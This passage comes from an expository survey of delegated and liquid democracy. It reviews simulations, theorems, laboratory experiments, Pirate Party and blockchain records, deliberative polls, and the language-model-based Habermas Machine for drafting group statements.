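The results are different again when people vote yes or no on many separate issues. In this part of the model, each voter has a fixed chance of disagreeing with the majority on any issue. With enough issues, nearly everyone who usually agrees with the majority chooses the same proxy, the active voter who agrees with the majority most often, and that person then decides every issue.

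Whether this helps depends on how many people are active. Suppose voters' chances of disagreeing with the majority are spread evenly from 0 to 66 per cent. With 11 active voters, the single proxy goes against the population's majority on about 6 per cent of issues, compared with about 12 per cent for an ordinary vote among the 11. With 51 active voters, the proxy does worse than the ordinary vote, going against the majority on about 1.3 per cent of issues compared with about 0.6 per cent.

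All these results depend on voters having a proxy close to their own position. *Representative Proxy Voting* (2020) quantifies this for candidates on a line. If every voter's favourite candidate is within a distance θ of their proxy's favourite, the winner under proxy voting is within θ of the winner under direct voting. This holds for voting rules that always elect a Condorcet winner and break ties consistently.

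Similarity on one issue may only weakly predict similarity on the next. In *Flexible representative democracy*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2024) simulated elected representatives voting on many yes-or-no issues, and counted how often the results matched a direct vote of the whole electorate. Giving popular representatives more weight on every issue did not noticeably improve the match compared with giving all representatives equal weight. Letting voters move their weight between representatives from one issue to the next could improve it substantially, and more so as more voters did so.

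This exposes a weakness in the simulations of 2004 and 2009, which use a single number both for the opinion that members vote on and for the similarity that makes them trust each other. Trust is therefore always based on the question being voted on. Rodriguez and Steinbock recognised that people trust different people on different subjects, and Rodriguez and Watkins suggested separate links for subjects such as education and health care. But two people who agree on most health policy can still disagree about a particular hospital.

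### A committee chosen through trust

Trust links can also select a committee. *Analysis of a networked social algorithm for collective selection of a committee* (Hernández, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2019) simulates people who answer 40 yes-or-no questions and rate the integrity of those they know. Each person then names the acquaintance with the best combined score for integrity and agreement with their own answers. The chain of choices from any person always leads to a closed circle, in which each person names the next. Members of these circles join the committee if they receive enough votes through the chains, and their votes on the committee count in proportion to the number they received.

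In one set of simulations, a committee of 78 agreed with a vote of all 2,500 people on 90 per cent of the questions. In a community of 40,000, a committee of 36 was enough to reach the same level of agreement. The larger population needed a smaller committee, the opposite of what Rodriguez and Steinbock's claim would suggest. Committees elected from a list of 100 random candidates had to be more than twice as large to do as well.

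Comparing the trust network with a lottery would have been a harder test. The simulated people form their opinions independently of one another, and most questions have a clear majority. Under these assumptions, 36 people drawn at random and voting with equal weight would match the whole community on about 90 per cent of the questions, and 78 would match it on about 93 per cent. In this simulation, the trust network therefore matches the community no better than a lottery would, although it does select people with a reputation for integrity.

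### Delegation on real ballots

Simulations based on made-up opinions can't show whether people who are similar in other ways would vote alike. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) starts from real ballots and simulates only which voters stay away and whom they choose as delegates.

Li and Pournaras draw mainly on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where about 1,700 residents distributed points among local projects competing for 50,000 francs. A survey of 222 of these voters covered their age, district and politics, and Li and Pournaras used the answers to estimate each person's expertise. In the simulation, the less expert half of the 222 don't vote but can delegate to someone from the most expert 10 per cent. They tend to choose a person of similar age and politics from the same part of town.

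Li and Pournaras compare the simulated result with the full-participation benchmark for these 222 voters. For every pair of projects, they check which one does better in each result. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two results agree. With three projects there are three pairs, so agreement on two of them gives an accuracy of 0.67.

Aarau used the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Under this rule, accuracy is 0.847 if the less expert half of voters simply stays away, and four of the 16 funded projects change. The projects that drop out include a free clothes exchange and a boule court, which had received 64 per cent of their points from the people who stay away.

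When every absent voter has a delegate, and delegates vote according to their own preferences, accuracy falls slightly, to 0.825. The clothes exchange still goes unfunded in 98 per cent of the runs and the boule court in 90 per cent. The delegates are older than the people they represent and give these projects few points, so delegation gives more weight to preferences that were already over-represented.

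Li and Pournaras also tried schemes in which delegates cast a ballot on behalf of their constituency, meaning themselves and everyone whose vote they carry. A *mean ballot* gives each project the average of the points that members of the constituency give it. A *median ballot* uses the median instead or, for a yes-or-no question, the majority's answer. In an *internal election*, the constituency votes on a bundle of projects for the delegate to support.

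The test was repeated on 20 participatory-budgeting elections in Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest, with 6,000 to 96,000 voters each, and on a survey of 60,000 Americans about 34 policy questions. The table shows how each scheme changes accuracy compared with leaving the absent voters out.

| What the delegate casts | Aarau | 20 city elections (median) | US policy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own preferences | −3% | 0% | −3% |
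| Mean ballot | +7% | – | – |
| Median ballot | 0% | −5% | 0% |
| Internal election | +2% | +0.5% | – |

The American result comes from a change on one question. When the less knowledgeable half abstained, the majority stayed the same on 33 of the 34 questions, and personal delegation reduced that to 32. Delegation could correct very little because the absent half mostly agreed with the rest. In the city elections, the median change in accuracy from personal delegation was 0 per cent, but the changes ranged from −14 to +3 per cent.

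Median ballots do badly in the city elections because each voter approves only a few projects. A majority of a constituency rarely approves any one project, so the delegate's ballot is nearly empty. In one Warsaw election, median ballots contained 2.8 approved projects on average, compared with 8.7 for ordinary ballots.

The mean ballot looks best partly because of arithmetic. If a delegate casts the average ballot of 11 people and it counts 11 times, each project receives exactly the points that the 11 would have given it themselves. Under a rule that only adds up points, the result would always match the benchmark. The Method of Equal Shares also depends on which voters support a project, so accuracy under that rule is 0.908 instead of 1. A delegate can cast this ballot only by knowing how everyone in the constituency would have voted, in which case the organisers could count those votes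 directly.

These simulations are a tougher test of delegation than the earlier ones because age, district and politics are imperfect guides to what people want from a budget. They still rest on guesses about behaviour. Li and Pournaras note that no study has shown that people who abstain from real elections would delegate instead if they could.

### Lost votes

Delegation is also meant to keep absent people's votes in the count. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulated voters who had about an even chance of abstaining, so direct voting lost around half the votes. When voters could name someone to vote for them by default, around 95 per cent of the votes still counted in groups of 20, and more in larger groups.

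But a delegate who fails to vote can lose many votes at once. Li and Pournaras simulated what would happen if the 30 per cent of delegates who carried the most votes failed to vote, as they might if attacked or pressured. When each absent voter had named a single delegate, an average of 26 per cent of all votes in the 20 city elections went uncounted.

Two proposed safeguards reduce the share of votes lost when delegates fail. Voters can name backup delegates in order of preference, and they can also fill in their own ballot, which counts if all their delegates fail. Backup delegates alone cut the loss to about 17 per cent. Adding the voter's own ballot cut it to 3 per cent. The loss can't go lower because delegates make up about 10 per cent of voters, and when 30 per cent of them fail, their own votes are lost.

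The 3 per cent figure applies when everyone who delegates also fills in a ballot. If only half do, the loss is about 10 per cent. People who have filled in a ballot have much less reason to delegate, since they have already done the work of voting.

Counting more votes also doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to what people want. In Aarau, voters' own ballots represented them better than their delegates did. Accuracy was 0.831 when all the delegates voted, and rose to 0.882 when the most popular 30 per cent of them failed and their followers' own ballots counted instead.

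### Following the crowd

Li and Pournaras also examined what happens if people can see how many votes each delegate has already attracted. If voters prefer popular delegates, whoever gets an early lead tends to keep it, and the outcome depends on the order in which people delegate. With a very strong preference for popular delegates, one person in the Aarau simulation received 94 per cent of the delegated votes, compared with 14 per cent when the choices were secret. Average accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

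The concentration is worse when delegates can pass votes on. In a separate simulation of 150 voters, nearly all the voting power reached a single delegate when choices were visible. When choices were secret, voting power remained as spread out as if about ten delegates had held equal shares.

Li and Pournaras therefore propose to encrypt the choices until voting closes and then publish them, so that anyone can check the count. How much this would help depends on how strongly people follow popular delegates. Nobody has measured this for delegated voting, but studies of other online networks suggest a weaker effect than the one that gave a single delegate 94 per cent. With the strongest effect that Li and Pournaras consider plausible, the most popular delegate in Aarau receives 64 per cent of the delegated votes, and accuracy is about 7 per cent lower than with secret choices.

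## Experiments and records of delegated voting

The simulations of delegation measured how closely a decision matches what everyone would have chosen. Researchers who test delegation on real people have instead mostly measured whether the group reaches the correct answer to a question on which everyone wants the same thing. These tests show whether delegation helps a group use what its better-informed members know.

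Condorcet's jury theorem shows what delegation has to compete with, since a large majority of independent voters can be far more reliable than any one of them. If an odd number *n* of such voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every *k* above *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With 15 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. If all 15 delegate to one expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, the group is right 70 per cent of the time. The expert is better than any one of them but worse than all of them together.

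A little delegation can still help. Suppose a group of five has an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, three members who are right 60 per cent of the time, and one who guesses.

| Who delegates to the expert | Expert's voting weight | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 68.4% |
| The guesser | 2 | 72.0% |
| The guesser and one other | 3 | 70.0% |

With three of the five votes, the expert decides alone. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight for an independent voter is proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. By this formula, the expert's vote should count about 2.1 times as much as that of a member who is right 60 per cent of the time, and the guesser's should have no weight. If the guesser abstains and a coin toss settles ties, the group is still right 68.4 per cent of the time, because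 the coin is right as often as the guesser.

### Theorems about large electorates

In a large electorate, nobody can easily see how many votes an expert already has. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, studied "local" delegation rules, under which voters decide using only information about the people they know. They wanted a rule that would make some groups more likely to be right than under direct voting, and never make a large group noticeably less likely to be right. They proved that no local rule can do both on every social network, even if people delegate only to someone better informed.

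In a hypothetical town of 1,001 people, the residents know only the doctor, who is right 70 per cent of the time, while everyone else is right 60 per cent of the time. A direct vote would almost certainly be right, but if everyone delegates to the doctor, the town is right only 70 per cent of the time. Each delegation looks sensible by itself, and no resident can see that 999 others have done the same.

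A strict limit on voting weight would prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it. In *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked when delegation is safe without such a limit. In their model, anyone can delegate to anyone, and chance determines who does. They proved that delegation does no harm if, as the electorate grows, the largest voting weight becomes a negligible share of the total and delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least some fixed amount.

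Several patterns of behaviour satisfy both conditions. In one, less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose delegates at random. The group improves because the people who keep their votes are more competent on average. Voting power also stays dispersed. If half of all voters delegate, an average person receives half a vote directly, a quarter of a vote from people two steps away, and so on, for a total of about one extra vote. Some people receive far more, but the largest weight grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the population. The conditions also hold if people tend to choose more competent delegates but don't always do so.

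These results assume independent votes. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, examine what happens when public information, such as an audit or a misleading news report, arrives after people have delegated but before the vote. Suppose a large electorate of ordinary voters, each right 60 per cent of the time whatever the report says, can delegate to a large number of specialists. Each specialist is right 95 per cent of the time if the report is accurate but 45 per cent if it is misleading, and the two cases are equally likely. Specialists are therefore right 70 per cent of the time on average, more often than ordinary voters. Yet delegating to them lowers the group's chance of being right from nearly 100 per cent to about 50 per cent, even if no specialist carries many votes, because the majority of specialists is almost always wrong when the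 report is misleading.

The example also works in reverse, since the specialists could improve the decision by delegating to people whose average accuracy is lower than their own. Gilbert and colleagues' safest rule lets people delegate only to someone who is clearly better in both situations. It keeps the guarantees of the simpler theory under some technical conditions, but it may leave few eligible delegates. It also needs reliable labels showing who is better in which situation, and the paper leaves open where those would come from.

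### How much people delegate in the laboratory

Whether delegation helps therefore depends on how much people use it. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) worked out the best amount of delegation in theory and then tested how much people delegate.

Their theorem covers groups of any finite size with at least one publicly known expert and at least two other members. Each of the others knows their own chance of being right, which can be anywhere between 50 per cent and the expert's chance. According to the theorem, some pattern of delegation always gives the group a better chance of being right than if everyone voted, and nobody could improve on it by changing only their own behaviour.

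When all members want the same thing, no member acting alone can improve on the pattern of behaviour that is best for the group. But if everyone voted, a member whose information is barely better than a coin toss could help the group by delegating. The best pattern must therefore include some delegation. There is no such guarantee for abstention, and whether delegation or abstention works better depends on the group.

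In the first experiment, participants had to guess whether a prize was in a green box or a purple box. The computer sent each of them a message suggesting a colour, and told them how likely the message was to be correct. For experts the figure was 70 per cent. For everyone else it was a random number between 50 and 70 per cent. The non-experts could vote or delegate to a random expert in some rounds, and vote or abstain in others. Mooers and colleagues ran two versions of this experiment with 150 participants each, mostly students. These were the predictions:

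| | Group of 5, one expert | Group of 15, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Group is right if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best share of non-experts to delegate | 21.5% | 16.2% |
| Group is right with that much delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Best share of non-experts to abstain | 40% | 40% |
| Group is right with that much abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |

Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as predicted. Even among people whose own message was at least 65 per cent reliable, 37 per cent delegated in groups of five, but only 9 per cent abstained when abstention was the alternative to voting.

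Delegation produced fewer correct decisions than voting by everyone in three of the four comparisons. Abstention did at least as well as voting by everyone in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, which isn't surprising given that the predicted gains were small and the methods usually gave the same result.

Mooers and colleagues then resampled the participants' choices to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment, and compared pairs of methods only on the decisions where they gave different results. Voting by everyone was right more often than delegation in 70 per cent of the repetitions with groups of five and 67 per cent with groups of 15. It was right more often than abstention in 44 and 31 per cent. Resampling can't add information that the 300 participants didn't provide, so this is only moderate evidence against delegation. The 70 per cent for groups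 of five is also an average of 85 per cent in one version of the experiment and 55 per cent in the other. The likely loss from delegation is small, at roughly two correct decisions in every hundred.

### The moving-dots task

Voters outside a laboratory don't know their exact chance of being right. In a second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched 300 dots move on a screen for one second. Either 3 or 5 per cent of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Participants reported the direction they thought they saw, then chose whether to vote. Half could delegate instead, and the other half could abstain. A delegated vote went to someone whose recent accuracy was in the top fifth of the group.

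Delegation was again much more common than abstention, and more than twice as common in groups of five. Voting by everyone produced correct decisions most often in groups of 5, 15 and 125. When Mooers and colleagues resampled these data, voting by everyone beat delegation in 87, 97 and 95 per cent of the repetitions. It beat abstention in 58, 69 and 48 per cent, which is close to a tie. The evidence against delegation is stronger in this experiment than in the first.

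Participants judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. In the version with more dots moving together, they thought experts were right 71 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 63 per cent. This might explain why they delegated so much, but it can't explain why they abstained so much less, since the gap remained after Mooers and colleagues accounted for these beliefs.

They suspect that people who delegate compare themselves only with the expert and forget the other voters, whose independent information is lost when they delegate too. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time should defer to someone who is right 70 per cent of the time if nobody else is voting. Abstaining, by contrast, makes people think about who will decide instead. Another explanation is that participants delegated to offset poorly informed voters. But in the first experiment they learned after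 each round how many others had delegated, and this barely changed their behaviour.

Both experiments gave experts a modest advantage. Suppose instead that one member of a group of five is right 90 per cent of the time and the others average 60 per cent. If everyone votes, the group is right about 79 per cent of the time. If everyone delegates to the expert, it is right 90 per cent of the time, so heavy delegation would be a good idea.

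### Delegating to people one knows

Mooers and colleagues told participants who the experts were, or picked the experts for them. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had to find their own. The 168 participants belonged to six groups of 14 to 50 people who already knew one another, in settings such as classrooms and company workshops. For each topic, such as recognising landmarks or predicting football results, they chose whether to answer eight yes-or-no questions themselves or delegate to someone in the group, before seeing the questions. Later they also answered the questions they had delegated, so that delegation could be compared with direct voting.

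Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, and less competent people delegated more often. By the formula that Berinsky and colleagues fitted to the data, the rate of delegation falls from about 57 per cent for someone who is right half the time to about 35 per cent for someone who is right 90 per cent of the time. People also had a slight tendency to choose more competent delegates. Votes were usually not concentrated in a few people. About 5 per cent of direct voters received five or more delegations, though one person once received more than half the votes.

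This behaviour resembles the patterns that the theorems show to be safe in large groups, but it is weaker evidence that delegation improves decisions. Mooers and colleagues point out that delegation didn't produce significantly more correct answers than majority voting in these experiments, and that there were few group decisions to compare. Berinsky and colleagues didn't test abstention or pay people for correct answers, but their results suggest that people can tell, to some extent, which of their acquaintances are knowledgeable. The other experiments didn't test this.

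### The Pirate Party's delegates

The best-known political use of liquid democracy is by the German Pirate Party, which adopted the online platform LiquidFeedback in 2010. One linguistics professor received so many delegations that the magazine *Der Spiegel* compared his vote to a decree. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which contain 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals.

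Most voters had no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. The distribution of delegations became more unequal over time. Yet when Kling and colleagues subtracted the delegated votes, 84.9 per cent of the results stayed the same. Voters with enough weight to decide a result used it to reverse the outcome only about a third of the time. People with many delegations sided with the majority more often than others did.

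Kling and colleagues think public voting encouraged this restraint, because members could see what their delegates did and take their votes back at once. They warn that the restraint might not last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) accepts that the most powerful delegates seem to have behaved responsibly, but argues that it would still be better to spread power more evenly. One way to do this is to let members name several acceptable delegates and have the system choose among them to keep the largest voting weight as small as possible.

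The figure of 84.9 per cent doesn't measure accuracy, because party proposals rarely have a known correct answer. It also doesn't show how the results compare with full participation, because removing the delegated votes shows only what the active voters wanted, not what the people who delegated would have chosen if they had voted themselves.

In *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2026), the computer scientist Davide Grossi and Andreas Nitsche, one of LiquidFeedback's developers, respond to the worry about concentration. They object to measuring a person's power by counting everyone who has delegated to them, directly or through others. LiquidFeedback suspends a delegation whenever the member who made it votes. If everyone has an even chance of voting, a vote from *d* steps away has only a (1/2)ᵈ chance of reaching the delegate. A delegate at the end of a chain of 10,000 people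 can therefore expect to cast only about two votes, including their own.

This is a good reason to distrust maps of delegations as measures of power, but it applies less to a popular delegate whom people choose directly. If 10,000 people each delegate straight to the same person, that person can expect to cast 5,001 votes. The result also depends on turnout. If only one member in ten votes, the delegate at the end of the long chain can expect about ten votes, and the one with 10,000 direct delegations can expect 9,001. The objection also applies less to Kling and colleagues' estimate of changed results, because they used the votes that people and their delegates cast.

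### Blockchain organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations now provide a second large body of records on delegated voting. These online organisations use software and members' votes to manage shared projects or money, in some cases billions of dollars. They usually give one vote per token, a digital asset that people can buy and sell.

Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, cites a 2023 study of 21 such organisations by Feichtinger and colleagues. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders, or fewer than ten delegates, held more than half the voting rights. Few token holders took part in votes. Liu's study of 50 organisations the same year found similar concentration and low participation.

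These figures can't show how much of the concentration comes from delegation, because some people own far more tokens than others. In the Pirate Party, each member started with one vote. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki, who studied delegation in 18 blockchain organisations, are more hopeful. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, published by a16z crypto, an investor in the industry, Hall writes that liquid democracy has potential but needs suitable infrastructure, incentives and culture.

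Strnad prefers partial abstention, in which people with many votes cast only some of them. This could bring an expert's weight closer to what their knowledge justifies without silencing anyone else. But it relies on people with many votes to care more about a correct decision than about getting their way, and to know how reliable their own judgement is.

### Questions of value

Strnad's analysis, like the experiments, assumes that one option is correct. He notes that this assumption is controversial for political and moral decisions. It may suit a technical question, such as whether a piece of software is secure, but not a choice between lower taxes and better schools. People who disagree about that choice aren't necessarily mistaken, so a larger electorate doesn't cancel out mistakes, and 60 per cent of people wanting lower taxes isn't evidence that lower taxes are correct.

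The experiments' estimates of lost accuracy therefore don't apply to decisions about values. People might still delegate too readily in these decisions, since they can overlook how many others have chosen the same delegate whatever the question is. Giving one delegate too many votes can then replace other people's wishes with the delegate's, rather than waste their information as it does on a factual question.

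How much this matters depends on whether delegates share their supporters' values, and competent delegates may not. In the Pirate Party, members had agreed with their future delegates on 61 per cent of earlier votes, compared with 51 per cent for random pairs of members. This weak match is consistent with Li and Pournaras's simulations on real ballots, in which delegates often failed to fund what absent voters wanted.

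Many public decisions combine questions of fact with questions of priorities. A resident voting on a flood wall may trust an engineer to estimate the risk of a flood but disagree with the engineer about how much to spend on preventing one. LiquidFeedback lets members choose a different delegate for each issue, but the flood wall is a single issue, so the resident can't delegate the risk estimate without also delegating the budget decision.

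## Experiments with deliberation and machine-drafted group statements

Votes and delegations start from the preferences people already have. Supporters of deliberative democracy think a group has no settled intention until its members have discussed the question and heard each other's reasons. The philosopher Jon Elster described an extreme version in 1986, in which discussion makes everyone agree and nobody needs to vote. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) call this naive because no large population will ever be unanimous. They defend the more modest idea that discussion improves the preferences people then vote on.

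This changes the full-participation benchmark to what the whole population would decide if everyone had discussed the question. A panel that moves away from current public opinion therefore isn't necessarily making an error. Nobody can observe the population's decision directly, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. Participants' opinions should change more than those of similar people who didn't take part, and separate groups that discuss the same question should move in the same direction. The effects should be strongest among people who learn the most, and people's policy choices should fit their reasons better than before.

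### Deliberative polls

In a *deliberative poll*, a method pioneered by the American political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring its members together for a weekend, and survey them again at the end. Participants get briefing materials with arguments for and against each option, discuss the issues in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another.

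*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on America in One Room, a large American deliberation experiment. In September 2019, 523 registered voters met in Dallas to discuss the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 voters answered the same surveys without attending. Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

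Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of the proposals, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were significantly closer on 20 of these. Republican opinion shifted by about 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, as did Democratic opinion on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. On average, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

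Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and the remaining change was hard to distinguish from the change in the control group. But just before the 2020 election, participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics, which then affected how they voted. This gap is harder to interpret than the changes over the weekend, which were measured by surveying the same people before and after.

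### Agreeing on what the question is

Discussion could also prevent majority cycles by making preferences more nearly single-peaked. List and colleagues measured how close a group is to single-peaked preferences by the largest share of participants whose rankings are all single-peaked along the same line. A higher share makes a Condorcet winner more likely. Among the three ducks the share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options. With four options it can fall to a third.

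Their example is a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power. Participants may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. If they come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, those who care most about the environment will rank wind first, then gas, then coal, and those who care most about cost will rank them in the reverse order. The two groups disagree about what to do, but they agree on what the question is about, and nobody ranks gas last.

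List and colleagues compared participants' rankings before and after several deliberative polls and found that preferences moved closer to single-peaked. The effect was larger on issues that people hadn't already heard much about, and among participants who knew more at the end. It wasn't a side effect of greater agreement, since agreement generally didn't increase.

People could also produce this pattern without thinking much, by copying the rankings held by politicians they like. The link with knowledge is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because some of the best-informed participants may also have copied their rankings.

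### Who steers the discussion

A moderator could push a group towards a conclusion. List and colleagues reply that moderators in deliberative polls are trained to intervene as little as possible, to stop anyone from dominating, and to avoid steering people towards or away from consensus. Organisers also assign participants to small groups at random. These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure a moderator's influence. A direct test would also assign moderators at random and check whether groups with different moderators reach different conclusions.

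Organisers have more power over the agenda. They choose the proposals, the experts and the briefing materials, and participants can't support an option they aren't offered. America in One Room had an advisory committee, whose members held differing views, to check its materials for balance. Democracy Journal reports that Fishkin's team asked liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals for a deliberative poll on democratic reform. Balance between left and right is some protection, but political scientists of all parties may share assumptions that other people don't.

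Another objection is that the panel stops resembling the public. It starts as a representative sample, but after three days its members have learned things that everyone else hasn't. Fishkin and colleagues answer that this is the purpose of the exercise. In their view, the panel's conclusions are a recommendation based on what people think once they have considered the arguments, and it doesn't matter much if participants later return to their earlier opinions.

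This is a good answer for an advisory panel. It is less convincing for a panel that makes binding decisions, because the public would have to live with a policy without having heard the reasons for it. If the participants had changed their minds again ten months later, even they might no longer support the policy.

### The Habermas Machine

Deliberative polls are expensive, and a conversation among thousands of people is impractical, so some researchers have tried using a language model to draft a statement on a group's behalf. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given several people's opinions and an instruction to find common ground, it can write a plausible paragraph in seconds, but it is difficult to make sure the group accepts what it writes.

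Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, addressed this by adding elections. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with groups of about five people, who never talk to each other directly:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
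2. A language model uses these opinions to draft 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. Repeating steps 2 to 4 produces four finalists.
5. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the participants vote again.
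7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It also prevents identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a less popular draft win.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on thousands of people in Britain, using a 2022 language model that was already dated when they published. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator, writing rival statements and earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were trained amateurs, so this result doesn't show how the system compares with professionals. Independent judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

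Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues asked 50 other groups to rank revisions that used their critiques and revisions that ignored them. The groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

The process also left groups less divided. The gap between the majority and minority shares of a group, which is 60 percentage points when four members are on one side and one is on the other, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. The 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator showed no such change. Those members did not talk to each other, so the comparison doesn't show whether the system does better than five people talking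 in a room. Human mediators seemed to bring people together just as well when the group preferred their statements, which suggests that the effect comes from having a good common statement rather than from having a machine write it.

Tessler and colleagues measured whose views the statements reflected. They used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because the minority had more to criticise. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

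Another test is whether opinion shifts in the same direction in separate groups. In 2023, 200 people chosen to match the British population discussed the same nine questions in small groups. Opinion shifted consistently on five questions, while views on Brexit didn't change. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

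One would expect this if discussion reveals a view that the wider public would also reach. But the same system wrote every group's statements, so a slant in the model could also have caused it. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the direction its members moved. That is reassuring, although a test on 200 people could miss a small bias.

### Criticism since 2024

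Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method can choose a statement that isn't common ground, because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if 51 per cent of the group slightly prefer it and regard the others as interchangeable.

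They propose giving every group of people a veto in proportion to its size. A group with a share *s* of the members can block a statement if

share of possible statements that all of them prefer to it > 1 − *s*

The insulted minority prefers 99 per cent of the statements to the insulting one. It can block that statement even if it makes up only 2 per cent of the group, because the percentage of statements it prefers (99) is higher than the percentage of people outside it (98). A minority of the same size can't block a statement it merely finds mediocre, because it prefers too few of the alternatives.

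At least one statement always survives these vetoes if the condition is loosened by a small margin, ε. Chooi and colleagues' method finds one by randomly sampling statements and voters, and the number of samples needed grows with 1/ε². In tests on preferences ChatGPT generated for imaginary voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that were far from meeting the condition. The guarantee also depends on which statements count as possible, so the vetoes will be biased if the model that supplies the statements is biased.

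Others object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without changing their minds.

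A related worry is that people approve of machine-written statements because the statements are vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on the Habermas Machine's statements. They counted a statement as ambiguous if readers would disagree about what it allows in particular cases. More ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to weaken support without reducing opposition. However, a language model simulated the readers, and in the one comparison with real readers, the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.48).

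Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that neither approval nor polite discussion shows that people reasoned together. He prefers the *Deliberative Reason Index*, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For every pair of participants, researchers then calculate how closely their ratings match and how closely their rankings match:

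index = 1 − 2 × average of | correlation of ratings − correlation of rankings |

The index falls when two people have the same concerns but rank the policies in opposite orders, but not when they differ on both to the same degree. A group can therefore get a perfect score of 1 while disagreeing about what to do, as long as its members' disagreements about policy match their disagreements about the reasons. The index has risen during successful citizens' assemblies. It would be useful in experiments like Tessler and colleagues', which recorded whether people's positions changed but not whether those positions fitted their reasons better.

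Flechtner used the index on groups made up entirely of AI agents. Across 1,980 discussions, the agents argued about as respectfully and as well as people do, but the index rose only slightly. The agents started out about a third as diverse as human assemblies, and their views spread out during discussion, whereas people's usually converge. This matters for proposals to replace participants with AI. *Habermolt* (2026) suggests AI representatives because an AI mediator doesn't save participants any reading or writing. The result is less damaging to the Habermas Machine, where people write the opinions and choose among the finalist statements.

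The largest open question is how well the method would work at scale. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a single statement for a very large group might be short and bland. They suggest working in tiers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could check the statement at every stage.

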